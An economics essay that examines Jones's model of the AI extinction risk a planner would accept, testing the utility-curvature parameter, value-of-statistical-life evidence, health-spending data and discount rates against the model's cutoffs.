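The model predicts that as people get richer, the amount they will pay to avoid a given risk of death rises faster than their incomes. The predicted elasticity of this amount with respect to consumption is γ + 1/v. Since 1/v is about 0.17, subtracting 0.17 from a measured elasticity gives an estimate of γ. This estimate is above 1 only if people who are 1% richer will pay over 1.17% more to avoid the same risk.

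The subtraction is approximate because most studies measure income, not consumption, and estimate the value of a whole remaining life (the VSL), which also rises when people live longer. But between 1950 and 2000 American life expectancy rose by 13% while income per person more than tripled, so longer lives would have added only about 0.1 to the elasticity.

### What workers earn for taking risks

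Many VSL estimates come from wages. If workers earn an extra $960 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their yearly chance of dying, the VSL is $9.6 million. Comparing such estimates across workers, countries or years with different incomes gives the income elasticity of the VSL.

Hall and Jones cite two studies in support of their prediction. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn studied how the VSL of American workers changed between 1940 and 1980, and James Hammitt, Jin-Tan Liu and Jin-Long Liu studied Taiwan in "Survival Is a Luxury Good". Hall and Jones read these studies as showing that the value of life grows roughly twice as fast as income, which they consider consistent with γ = 2.

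The American evidence is weaker than that summary implies. Viscusi and Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) puts Costa and Kahn's elasticities at 1.5 to 1.7. Subtracting 0.17 gives a γ of about 1.3 to 1.5.

Viscusi and Masterman's own estimates are lower still. They collected 953 VSL estimates from 68 wage studies, with 763 of the estimates for the United States and the rest for 13 other countries. They measured how the VSL varied with the average income of the workers in each sample, giving every study its own baseline so that differences in method between studies would not distort the result. The elasticity was 0.72 for the United States and 1.08 for the other countries.

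They also corrected for publication bias. Economists know that the VSL should be positive, so they are less likely to publish a study that finds a negative or very low value, and the imprecise studies that do get published tend to report values that are too high. The correction lowered the American elasticity to 0.52, which is significantly below 1. The corrected figure for other countries was 1.10, almost the same as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.25.

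Most earlier reviews also found elasticities below 1. Viscusi and Aldy (2002), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and estimated 0.5 to 0.6. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys that ask people directly what they would pay for safety, and found elasticities of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

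The table converts the main estimates into values of γ, with v fixed at 6. The last column applies each γ to a one-shot gamble in which society risks extinction for a permanent tenfold rise in consumption.

| Evidence | Income elasticity of the VSL | Implied γ | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Masterman, United States | 0.52 | 0.35 | 47% |
| Viscusi and Masterman, other countries | 1.10 | 0.93 | 29% |
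| Costa and Kahn, 1940–1980 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.33 to 1.53 | 21% to 18% |
| Hall and Jones's "roughly twice" | 2.0 | 1.83 | 15% |

If the American figure of 0.52 is right, flow utility has no ceiling, and a planner would accept a nearly 50% chance of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption. That would remove much of the contrast between wealth and long life that Jones's argument depends on.

Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, reported that U.S. regulators typically assumed an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6 when adjusting the VSL for income growth. If real incomes doubled, the VSL would rise by between a third and a half under that assumption, but would roughly triple under Costa and Kahn's estimates.

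Hammitt and Robinson also warned that elasticities this low give nonsensical values for much poorer populations. Viscusi and Masterman put average income in the poorest countries at about $620 a year. Scaling the American VSL down to that income with an elasticity of 0.52 gives $931,000, or about 1,500 years' income. An elasticity of 2 gives only about $1,000, less than two years' income. An elasticity of 1 gives a more plausible $107,000.

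No single elasticity seems to fit all incomes. Viscusi and Masterman found that the elasticity fell from 2.6 among the lowest VSL estimates in their sample to about 0.35 among the highest. In Jones's formula the elasticity also falls as people get richer, but never below γ, so the formula can't produce an elasticity of 0.35 if γ is above 1.

We could fit the whole pattern by letting γ fall with income, so that extra consumption loses its value more slowly for the rich than for the poor. That would matter a great deal to a planner deciding how much risk to take for enormous wealth. But the evidence is indirect. Viscusi and Masterman ranked the estimates by the size of the VSL, not by workers' incomes, and when they tested directly whether the elasticity changes with income, they found no significant effect. Only two of the 13 foreign countries, India and Pakistan, were poor.

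### Why comparisons over time give higher numbers

Costa and Kahn followed a country as it got richer, while most of the lower estimates come from comparing groups of people with different incomes. Both methods have problems.

When researchers compare workers in the same period, those with higher pay may not be richer in the sense the model requires, because some are having an unusually good year and will save most of the extra money. If their consumption rises by less than their income, the price they put on safety will also rise by less. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. For γ = 2 to produce an elasticity of 0.52, consumption would have to be only 0.24% higher for each 1% of extra income. Viscusi and Masterman also used the average income of each sample, which evens out many individuals' good and bad years.

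Workers also choose their jobs, and those who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous work. The extra pay in those jobs may therefore be a poor measure of what everyone else would demand. If this sorting differs between high-paid and low-paid workers, it will bias the elasticity in a direction we can't predict without more information.

Published estimates from other countries may also be poor evidence of how income affects the value of life. They average $15.6 million, compared with $13.0 million for the United States, even though the foreign workers earned about 30% less. Viscusi and Masterman think this is because researchers elsewhere used American results to judge what a reasonable answer looked like.

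Following one country over time avoids some of these difficulties and is closer to Jones's question, which is about a whole society getting richer. But many other things changed in America between 1940 and 1980, including medicine, education and the kinds of work people did. If any of these changes made people care more about safety, Costa and Kahn's method would attribute the effect to income. Their estimates also come from only one country, while Viscusi and Masterman compared hundreds of results.

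Thomas Kniesner, Viscusi and James Ziliak provide some support for a higher figure, using panel data on American workers rather than a pure time series. According to Viscusi and Masterman, the study found elasticities above 1, though lower ones for workers with higher incomes. The wage evidence as a whole still favors an elasticity nearer 1 than 2.

None of these studies tests the premise that added years keep their full value. If later years were worth less, the VSL would be lower by the same proportion for rich and poor, so its income elasticity would not change.

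### Whether Americans spend as the model predicts

Hall and Jones projected that the best health share in 2050 would be above 30% in most scenarios, and enough time has passed to compare their projections with actual spending. Healthcare Economist's *How much does the US spend on health care?* (2026) gives official figures for health spending of 18.0% of GDP in 2024 and 18.4% in 2025, and a government forecast of 20.6% in 2034.

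Those percentages look low beside Hall and Jones's partly because they are shares of all GDP. Hall and Jones divided health spending by consumption plus government purchases, leaving out investment, and got 15.4% for 2000. Consumption and government purchases make up roughly 85% of American GDP, so 18.0% of GDP is about 21% on their measure, and the forecast for 2034 is about 24%. Both are slightly below a straight line from 15.4% in 2000 to 30% in 2050, which would pass through 22% in 2024 and 25% in 2034.

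However, the rise has not been steady. US health spending was already about 18% of GDP in 2009. It then appeared to have peaked after decades of growth from 5% in 1960, according to Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025). In 2023 it was 17.6%, according to the *National Health Expenditure Projections 2024-2033 Forecast Summary* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. A recession inflated the 2009 figure by shrinking GDP, but the long pause still fits poorly with a theory in which richer people always want to spend a larger share on health.

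The expected growth to 2034 is also weak evidence for the theory, because it has other explanations. *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, a summary from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, attributes the near-term increase to greater use of care and spending on prescription drugs, with medical prices also rising faster than other prices. To find out whether income is responsible, economists need a case where incomes changed for reasons unrelated to health.

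### An experiment with oil prices

*Income and Health Spending* (Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2013) found such a case in the oil boom and bust of the 1970s and 1980s. The price of a barrel rose from $3.35 in 1970 to $37.38 in 1980, then fell to $15.04 by 1986. These swings affected incomes much more in places with a lot of oil than in places without it.

The study divided the American South into 99 local economies, 30 of which had large oil fields, and followed them from 1970 to 1990. In 1970 the areas with and without oil had similar populations, incomes and hospital spending. If hospital spending rose faster in the oil areas when oil prices went up, higher income was the likely cause.

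People also moved to the oil areas for work, and most of them were young and rarely needed a hospital. Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for this by weighting each age group by its usual number of days in hospital. They found that a 1% rise in local income increased hospital spending by 0.72%, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper bound was 1.13%. The estimate was 0.80% without the population adjustment and 0.67% when they adjusted only for the number of residents.

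An elasticity of 0.72 means that health spending's share of GDP should fall as people get richer. Real income per person roughly doubled between 1960 and 2005. By this estimate, that would have cut the share from 5% to about 4%, but it rose to 16%. Even an elasticity at the top of the confidence interval would explain only half a percentage point of that 11-point increase.

The result is hard to reconcile with Hall and Jones's account of history. In their model, the ratio of health spending to consumption equals v times the health elasticity. If the health elasticity were constant, γ = 2 would imply that health spending rises by about 2.2% for each 1% rise in consumption. For health spending to rise by only 0.72%, the health elasticity would have to fall by about 1.4% for each 1% rise in consumption, but Hall and Jones believe it declines very gradually.

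Acemoglu and colleagues checked whether they had missed a larger effect. They found elasticities above 1 for obvious luxuries such as recreation, so their method could have detected one for hospitals. They got almost the same answer using changes over decades instead of single years. They had good local data only for hospitals, which account for nearly two-fifths of health spending, but the less precise data on other kinds of care showed no sign of a higher elasticity.

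The study's largest gap is that it can't measure effects that reach the whole country at once. If rising American incomes encourage companies to invent new treatments, both the oil areas and their neighbors get them, so comparing the two won't show the effect. Nor will it show the effect of changes to Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that the effect through inventions is large, because hospitals in areas that were getting richer did not adopt new technologies noticeably faster. That argument is reasonable, but a hospital's decision to buy an existing machine is different from a company's decision to develop one.

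### Does insurance hide people's preferences?

Evidence from individuals is, if anything, less favorable to the theory. In the United States, people with higher incomes spend little more on health than people with lower incomes, and sometimes less. Such simple comparisons are unreliable because poor health can reduce income. In a cleaner test, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a large trial in the 1970s, gave some families an unexpected payment of up to $250 and found no significant effect on their use of health care. But a one-time payment that small would hardly change anyone's lifetime wealth, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of becoming permanently richer.

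Hall and Jones reply that insurance hides the effect of income. When an insurer pays most of the bill, two patients with the same coverage will get similar treatment whatever they earn, and a patient willing to pay for more may be unable to. They point out that exercise, which no insurer provides, does appear to be a luxury. Among people with desk jobs, those with high wages seem to exercise more, even though their time is worth more. They call this evidence informal, and other factors, such as education, could explain it.

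A better test uses a quirk in the Social Security rules that gave some retirees larger pensions than others of nearly the same age. Acemoglu and colleagues report that John Moran and Kosali Simon used this difference to study spending on prescription drugs and found an income elasticity above 1. The result fits Hall and Jones's reply well because retirees often had to pay for their own prescription drugs, most of which Medicare did not cover until 2006.

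The insurance argument is weaker against the oil study. When a whole area gets richer, hospitals can improve their services and insurers can offer more generous plans. Richer areas did employ a larger proportion of highly trained nurses, yet total spending still grew more slowly than income. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that American institutions helped to produce this result, so it does not directly show how much households value health. The study is strong evidence that rising income did not cause most of the growth in the health share, but much weaker evidence about γ.

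### Curvature in saving, investment and work

Hall and Jones based their choice of γ = 2 on research into saving, asset prices and labor supply, not on health spending or the VSL.

We can estimate γ from how people's saving responds to interest rates. In the standard model, when the interest rate rises by one percentage point, people plan for their consumption to grow 1/γ percentage points faster per year. That is a full point if γ = 1 and half a point if γ = 2, so a weak response implies a high γ.

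The level of interest rates is much less informative about γ. Hall and Jones assume a 6% return on saving and consumption growth of about 2% a year. With γ = 2, these figures imply that people discount the future by 1.7% a year, the rate in their full model. With γ = 1, the figures fit equally well if people discount it by 3.7% a year.

Asset prices show how much people dislike risk. Investors demand a higher average return from shares than from safe bonds, and this premium should be larger the more steeply the value of an extra dollar falls. But Trammell points out in his work on new products that people's choices between shares and bonds suggest a higher γ than their saving does. A value of 2 is therefore a compromise, since the same formula doesn't fit both kinds of behavior very well.

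For labor supply, suppose a woman's wage and consumption both rise by 1%. An hour's pay buys 1% more, but each dollar is worth γ% less to her, so the well-being from an hour's pay changes by (1 − γ)%. If γ = 1, she has no reason to change her hours. If γ = 2, doubling her wage and consumption halves the well-being from an hour's pay, which gives her a strong reason to work less.

Over the past century and a half, working hours in rich countries have fallen, but by far less than wages have risen, which suggests a γ somewhat above 1. The economist Raj Chetty, whom Hall and Jones cite on labor supply, used people's responses to wages to work out an upper limit on γ. That limit makes very high values implausible, but it is not evidence that γ is as high as the limit.

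Surveys of life satisfaction give another rough indication. Average reported satisfaction rises by about the same amount with each doubling of income, the pattern γ = 1 would produce. But respondents usually choose a number from 0 to 10, and nobody knows whether a step from 7 to 8 represents the same gain in well-being as a step from 5 to 6. A scale that stops at 10 also can't show whether well-being has a ceiling.

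### Which kind of curvature the argument needs

Growiec and Prettner's caution about using one number for different attitudes also applies here. γ can represent dislike of risk, dislike of uneven consumption over time, and how much a society should dislike inequality, but in reality the three could differ.

Jones's argument depends mainly on how willing people are to risk death for much greater wealth. Their choices between shares and bonds are only indirect evidence of this, because investors risk bankruptcy rather than death and few expect to become ten times richer.

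Attitudes to uneven consumption over time also matter, because the planner adds up years in which people keep getting richer. The basic calculation leaves out inequality because everyone alive consumes the same amount. Inequality would matter if the gains from AI went mostly to people who were already rich.

Choices between money and safety match the planner's problem most closely, but they give the lowest estimates of γ, which is awkward for Jones. The evidence for a γ above 1 comes mainly from saving, investment and working hours, along with a few studies of how the VSL changes over time. Overall, the evidence makes a γ slightly above 1 plausible but does not establish it, and a γ of 2 is towards the high end.

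The difference between "slightly above 1" and 2 matters for the extinction calculation. With v fixed at 6, the utility ceiling is 6 + 1/(γ − 1), which is 7 when γ = 2, 8 when γ = 1.5 and 11 when γ = 1.2. The largest extinction risk that infinite consumption could justify in a one-shot gamble is then 14%, 25% and 45%, respectively. Keeping that limit below 25% requires γ above 1.5, which means the VSL must rise by more than about 1.67% for every 1% rise in income. Costa and Kahn's estimates reach that level only at the top of their range.

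## How halving mortality raises the tolerable risk

The extinction risk that wealth alone could justify varies widely across the plausible range of curvature, while the risk that longer life could justify varies much less. In Jones's model of both benefits, halving mortality alone justifies a risk of about 25%, and that figure barely changes as the curvature parameter γ goes from 1 to 3. It depends much more on how the planner discounts the future.

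### The planner's sum over time

Jones's first model packed all the growth and danger into a single moment. In his second, the future unfolds year by year. Consumption per person grows at a constant rate g, births add a share b to the population each year, and deaths remove a share m. The planner multiplies each year's population by its flow utility, discounts at the pure rate ρ, and adds up the results:

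U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · N₀e^((b−m)t) · u(c_t) dt

Here N₀ is today's population. The two exponentials combine into e^(−rt), where r = ρ − b + m is the effective discount rate.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on Olivier Blanchard's 1985 "perpetual youth" model, in which mortality is enough to make people discount the future at a constant rate. A constant yearly risk of extinction leads to the same form of discounting.

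Putting Jones's utility function into the sum gives

U(g, m) = N₀ · [ ū/r + c₀^(1−γ)/(1−γ) · 1/(r + (γ−1)g) ]

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person alive today is

7/r − 1/(r + g).

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the utility ceiling of 7 from now on. The second subtracts the shortfall from that ceiling, which is 1 unit a year today and shrinks as people get richer. Faster growth can only reduce the second term. Lower mortality reduces r, which increases the first term, the much larger of the two.

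With a one-time extinction risk of δ, adopting the AI raises expected welfare as long as (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), so the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

### The cutoffs

Jones keeps the value of a life-year at 6 and sets r at 2%, or 1.5% if AI halves mortality. In the model, AI either raises growth from 2% to 10% or produces a *singularity*, meaning immediate infinite consumption.

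With γ = 2, the sums are short enough to do by hand:

- Without AI, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
- With 10% growth, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.
- With 10% growth and halved mortality, it is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.

The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%, for growth alone and 1 − 325/458, or 29.0%, for growth and longer life together. Since a year at today's consumption is worth 6 units, raising growth from 2% to 10% forever adds the equivalent of fewer than three years of life per person. Halving mortality as well brings the gain to 22 years.

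Jones's formula also gives the cutoff for extinction risk when mortality is halved but growth stays at 2%, a case he doesn't report. Welfare is then 7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 438.1, and the cutoff is 25.8%. The third column of the table shows this case for each curvature, beside Jones's own results.

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | Halved mortality, growth still 2% | 10% growth and halved mortality | Singularity | Singularity and halved mortality |
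|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 as a stand-in for logarithmic utility. Exactly logarithmic utility gives almost the same figure for halved mortality, 28.4%.

In the SIEPR article, Jones said that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity." That is nearly right for γ = 2 or 3, because 10% growth soon brings utility most of the way to its upper bound, and infinite consumption can add only the remainder. It is wrong for near-logarithmic utility, where going from 10% growth to a singularity raises the cutoff from 35% to 93%.

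The 7.1% for a singularity is half the 14% that infinite consumption could justify if people would otherwise stay at today's consumption forever. Jones's formula for this case is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r),

where g₀ is growth without AI. With γ = 2 the first factor is 1/7, the one-shot gamble at today's consumption. The second is 1/2, because ordinary growth of 2% would eventually remove half of the discounted shortfall anyway. A society that expects to get rich without AI has less reason to gamble on getting rich with it.

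Jones's later summaries round these results differently. The SIEPR article describes a jump from 4% to "25 percent or even more." *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts the cutoff for growth at 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, although the working paper gives 4.9% for γ = 2. All of them give roughly 25% for halved mortality.

### Why curvature hardly matters for longer life

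As γ rises from 1.01 to 3, the cutoff falls by a factor of 18 for faster growth but by less than three percentage points for halved mortality.

To see why, suppose that consumption never grows. Every year then has the same flow utility, u, and welfare per person alive today is u/r. The cutoff for halved mortality is

1 − (u/0.02)/(u/0.015) = 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

The utility of a year cancels out, leaving only the two effective discount rates, so the cutoff doesn't depend on how much a year is worth or how steeply marginal utility falls. The cutoffs in the table are slightly above 25% because consumption does grow, which makes later years a little better, and longer life gives those years more weight. The improvement is tiny with γ = 3 but larger with logarithmic utility, which raises the cutoff to 28%.

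This near-independence no longer holds when γ is well below 1. The American wage studies reviewed by Viscusi and Masterman imply a γ of about 0.35. At that value, ordinary growth makes distant years so much better than present ones that halved mortality alone would justify an extinction risk of about 58%. A low γ therefore makes Jones's planner accept more risk for longer life as well as for greater wealth.

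Like curvature, income has little effect on the extinction risk a society would accept for halved mortality. With γ = 2, a society that consumed half the American average would accept a 10% risk for faster growth, about twice the American figure. For halved mortality it would accept 26.7%, less than one percentage point above the American figure. A society ten times richer than America would accept only 0.5% for growth, but still 25.1% for halved mortality. Rich and poor countries could therefore agree almost completely about an AI that only lengthened lives, even if they disagreed sharply about one that only made people richer.

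Sharply diminishing returns to consumption explain why the cutoff for growth is so low, but the cutoff for longer life would be at least as high without them. Jones introduces the result by citing both these diminishing returns and the increasing value of life. The value of a year of life measured in goods does rise quickly with income, but the planner isn't trading goods for years here. Doubts about whether γ is as high as 2 therefore weaken the 4.9% figure much more than the 25% one.

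How much faster growth adds to the tolerable risk, beyond what halved mortality alone justifies, depends on the curvature of utility. With γ = 2, it adds only about three percentage points, because utility has a ceiling that people who live longer would come close to anyway. It adds 29 points when utility is near-logarithmic, since utility then keeps rising with consumption and longer lives let people enjoy more of the increase.

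With constant consumption, the cutoff for any medical gain equals the reduction in yearly mortality divided by the effective discount rate. For halved mortality, this is 0.5%/2%, or 25%. Lowering mortality by only a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would justify a risk of 5%, which is as much as the planner with γ = 2 would accept for raising growth from 2% to 10%. Abolishing mortality would justify a risk of 50%.

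### Lives against lives

Jones says the cutoffs are high because lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units." The summary of his lecture at Markus' Academy describes the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption." Both change the chance of being alive, so the planner can compare them directly. Growth has to be converted into utility first, and large gains in consumption become small gains in utility.

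When both dangers are spread evenly over time, and δ is a yearly probability, a person's chance of surviving T years is

exp[−(δ + m)T],

so halving mortality would exactly offset an added extinction risk of 0.5% a year. In his 2025 slides, Jones makes the same point by observing that each person dies either from cancer or from AI.

An extinction risk of that size accumulates to 39% over a century. A planner who considers only individual survival would still see no loss in a world where people would live twice as long, barring extinction, but humanity had a 39% chance of ending within a hundred years.

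In the second model the extinction risk comes all at once, while the medical benefit arrives slowly. Suppose society accepts a 25% risk in return for halved mortality. The chances that someone alive today will still be living at later dates are:

| Years from now | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the decision | 100% | 75% |
| 25 | 78% | 66% |
| 50 | 61% | 58% |
| 100 | 37% | 45% |
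| 200 | 14% | 28% |

For the first 57 years she is less likely to be alive than if society had refused. After that she is more likely to be alive, and the advantage lasts for centuries. (These figures inherit the assumption that people don't age, which is why one person in seven lives past 200 even without AI.)

Someone who gave every year equal weight would readily accept a 25% risk of extinction to double her life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. A 75% chance of a 200-year life expectancy gives her 150 expected years, compared with 100 without AI, and she would accept any risk below 50%. In Jones's model, the gamble breaks even at a risk of only 25%, because discounting reduces the value of the later years, where all the gains are.

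### How the discount rate sets the answer

With mortality falling from 1% to 0.5%, the rule for constant consumption becomes

δ* = 0.5% / (ρ − b + 1%).

The only number left to choose is ρ − b, the pure discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones assumes is 1%. The next table shows the results of his formulas at other values, with γ = 2 in the columns that involve growth.

| ρ − b | Effective rate without AI | Effective rate with halved mortality | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for halved mortality, constant consumption | Cutoff for 10% growth and halved mortality |
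|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 25% | 29.0% |
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 50% | 52.1% |

Lowering the discount rate from 3% to zero quadruples the cutoff for halved mortality, while raising γ from 1.01 to 3 changes it by three percentage points. The lower discount rate reduces the cutoff for growth, because a more patient planner gives more weight to the distant future, when ordinary growth would have made people rich without AI.

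The cutoff depends heavily on the choice of discount rate. Tom Houlden, who extended the first model to allow for growth after the AI's shutdown, mentions that the White House has endorsed a rate of 2% and that Britain uses 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project. Replacing Jones's 1% with those rates would give cutoffs of about 17% and 11% for halved mortality. But governments apply them to money, and one reason to discount money is that people will probably be richer later and need it less. Jones's utility function already allows for that, so using the official rates here would count it twice.

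Hall and Jones offer a better comparison, since their discount rate of 1.7% applies to well-being and they chose it to fit people's saving when γ = 2. This rate gives a cutoff of about 19%. If γ is 1, the same saving behaviour fits a rate of 3.7%, and the cutoff falls to about 11%. So curvature indirectly affects the value of longer life, through what it implies about people's patience.

Many philosophers think it is wrong to give well-being less weight merely because it comes later. A planner who agrees might still discount for the chance that humanity dies out from a cause other than AI. Houlden notes that a 1% yearly risk of such extinction has the same effect as discounting at 1%. A medical advance therefore justifies accepting less extinction risk from AI in a world that is already dangerous, because fewer people will survive to benefit from it.

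### Where cutoffs above 90% come from

People who care a great deal about future generations usually think their concern makes extinction worse and justifies more caution. This holds in Jones's model when AI brings only wealth. If γ is above 1, the cutoff for a singularity approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. Society would be risking an almost unlimited future for a gain that mostly benefits the first generations, since later ones would have grown rich anyway. Jones compares this to the philosopher William MacAskill's argument in *What We Owe the Future*.

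The result reverses when mortality is halved. Jones recalculates the cutoffs for a singularity after lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, so that the birth rate exceeds the pure discount rate.

| Curvature, γ | Singularity, ρ − b = −0.45% | Singularity and halved mortality, ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 91.0% |

A planner with γ = 2 would refuse a 4% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, but would accept a 90% risk if mortality also halved. Jones calls this the surprise in his results and says the figures are very similar with 10% growth instead of the singularity.

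Without AI, mortality is 1% a year and the effective discount rate is −0.45% + 1% = 0.55%. With AI, mortality falls to 0.5% and the effective rate to −0.45% + 0.5% = 0.05%. A constant stream of well-being is worth its yearly amount divided by the effective rate, so the future is worth 182 years of well-being without AI and 2,000 years with it. A one-in-eleven chance of the larger future is therefore worth as much as the certainty of the smaller one, which makes a 91% chance of extinction acceptable.

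Jones picked −0.45% to keep the sums finite, and the cutoff is very sensitive to that choice. At −0.40%, halved mortality with constant consumption would justify a risk of 83%, and at −0.49%, a risk of 98%. At −0.50%, the future with AI has infinite value, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. The medical advance is the same in each case, but the cutoff rises because the formula divides by a number that approaches zero.

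Life expectancy in this world is still only 200 years, and the rest of the 2,000 years comes from additional people. The model holds the birth rate fixed as a share of the population, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster (or shrink more slowly) forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives those extra people almost full weight.

Jones recognizes the problem and offers a second example to show that the result doesn't depend on it. Suppose that N people are born every year, each lives for exactly LE years, and nobody discounts anything. Yearly welfare is then (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c). Doubling LE doubles the total, so a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%. Longer life can therefore justify a very large risk without endless population growth, but 50% is well below 91% because the example removes the compounding.

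In a later version of the model, which Houlden describes, people discount the later years of their own lives at one rate, and Jones's planner discounts later generations at another. With constant consumption and people discounting their own futures at 1% a year, a life is worth 1/(1% + 1%) = 50 years of undiscounted well-being at today's mortality and 1/(1% + 0.5%) = 67 years at half of it. If AI doesn't change the number of births, every generation's total rises by a third, so the cutoff is 25% whatever rate the planner applies to later generations.

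That explains why the cutoff for γ = 3 is 25% in Jones's 2025 slides, even with a social discount rate of zero, but more than 90% in his working paper with low discounting. In the slides, a planner's concern for the distant future no longer inflates the value of a longer life. The cutoff depends instead on how much people discount their own later years. It is 25% if they discount them at 1%, 12.5% at 3%, and 50% if they don't discount them at all.

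## Do added years lose value too?

Jones puts the importance of curvature in the utility of consumption first among the insights of his paper on AI. In his model, each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the last, but extra years of life lose value only through the discount for time.

### A coin-flip over length of life

Adding up utility across years implies a particular attitude to risk. Suppose a woman doesn't discount the future and consumes today's American average every year, which gives her 6 units of utility a year. Forty more years are worth 240 units to her. A coin-flip between 80 more years and immediate death is worth half of 480, which is also 240. Under the model, she should therefore be indifferent between the two, and should prefer the coin-flip if heads brought 81 years.

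To test this on yourself, suppose a doctor guarantees you exactly 40 more years in good health, but also offers you a pill with a 50% chance of doubling them and a 50% chance of killing you tonight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that few people would accept such a bet, and that they might still refuse if a pill that worked also brought them $10,000 or a bonus year.

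Someone might refuse the pill without valuing later years less. She might not want to risk leaving young children without a parent, or she might be impatient, since the extra years wouldn't start for four decades. If she discounts her own future at 1% a year, she should prefer any guarantee longer than 32 years to the pill, and at 3% a year, any guarantee longer than 20. Still, anyone who would refuse the pill for her own sake and doesn't think of herself as impatient disagrees with the model. Jones's 50% cutoff for a doubled lifespan without discounting is the same coin flip, applied to everybody at once.

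### Letting length have a curve of its own

The simplest way to model added years losing value is to raise length of life, x, to a power α, so that lifetime utility is x^α·u(c). This length elasticity α is 1 in the basic model. If α is 0.5, a life has to be four times as long to be worth twice as much.

Hall and Jones's prediction that the health share rises with income still holds after this change, even with α near zero, because a low α cuts the best ratio of health spending to consumption by the same proportion at every income.

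The risk cutoff has no such protection, because the planner compares the value of a long life with the value of a shorter one. If AI doubles lifespans and nobody discounts the future, the gamble breaks even when

(1 − δ) × (2x)^α × u(c) = x^α × u(c),

which gives δ* = 1 − 2^(−α). The next table shows this cutoff for several values of α. Its last column applies the same power to the case behind Jones's 25%, where halved mortality raises a life from 50 discounted years to 67, so the cutoff is 1 − 0.75^α.

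| Length elasticity, α | Guaranteed years as good as a coin-flip between 80 and none | Cutoff for a doubled lifespan, no discounting | Cutoff for halved mortality, 1% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.74 | 31 | 40% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 4 weeks | 7% | 3% |

(The second column leaves out discounting. The third is the same whether the power applies to life expectancy or to the length each person actually lives, as long as the yearly chance of death is constant.)

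At α = 0.1, halved mortality justifies less extinction risk than the 4.9% that Jones's planner would accept for 10% growth with γ = 2. That would remove the contrast between wealth and long life, which is the point of his paper. But as the second column shows, a person with that α would rather have four guaranteed weeks than an even chance of 80 years, which is a strange preference. Halved mortality justifies no more risk than faster growth only if α is about 0.17 or lower. Someone with that α who also discounts at 1% would take a single guaranteed year over the even chance of 80. Very few people can feel that way, so a credible amount of curvature lowers Jones's figure for longer life but leaves it above his figure for wealth.

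These calculations count years from today. If we instead apply the curve to a whole life, including the years already lived, the results for adults change greatly. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, a 40-year-old who would live to 120 with AI and to 80 without it would accept a 43% risk of dying now, compared with 29% if only her remaining years count. With α = 0.1, she would accept 38% instead of 7%. She accepts more risk because the curve gives the most value to the first 40 years of life, which she has already lived. A newborn has lived none of them, so his cutoff stays at 29% or 7%. Curvature over whole lives therefore makes extinction much worse for the young than for the old. Experimenters normally ask about remaining years, so their estimates don't show which version is right.

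### Bommier's separation of welfare from caution

The economist Antoine Bommier has argued since the 2000s that the standard model implicitly assumes people are neutral towards risk about how long they live. His alternative still adds up the full utility of each year, but then applies a second function to the total, which levels off as the total grows. Expected utility is the average value of this second function over the possible lifetimes.

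Suppose the second function is a square root. A guaranteed 40 years, with a total of 240, scores 15.5. The coin flip scores half the square root of 480, or about 11, so the person refuses it. Her 80th year is no worse than her first, but she isn't willing to risk the first 40 years to get the second 40.

If consumption never changes, a power function applied to the total ranks gambles over lifespan exactly as x^α does. The two accounts differ in how a planner should treat people's caution. On the first, later years contain less of what matters, so the planner should count them for less. On Bommier's, somebody could object that welfare is what happens in each year, that the years are equally good, and that the caution is a kind of mistake. But the planner would then accept on everybody's behalf a bet that each of them would turn down. Jones's planner takes her values from the trades people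 make between money and safety, so it would be odd for her to ignore how they feel about gambling with their remaining years.

Bommier also showed that aversion to this kind of risk can look like impatience, and he proposed it as a reason why people discount the future. For one family of curves the match is exact. Discounting at a constant rate k makes a life of length T worth

(1 − e^(−kT))/k,

which is also the standard formula for a person with constant absolute aversion to risk about T, who doesn't discount at all. Her choices between lifespans can't tell an observer which of the two she is. Jones's 1% discount rate therefore already contains some caution about length, whatever he meant by it, and adding a further curve on top may count the same reluctance twice.

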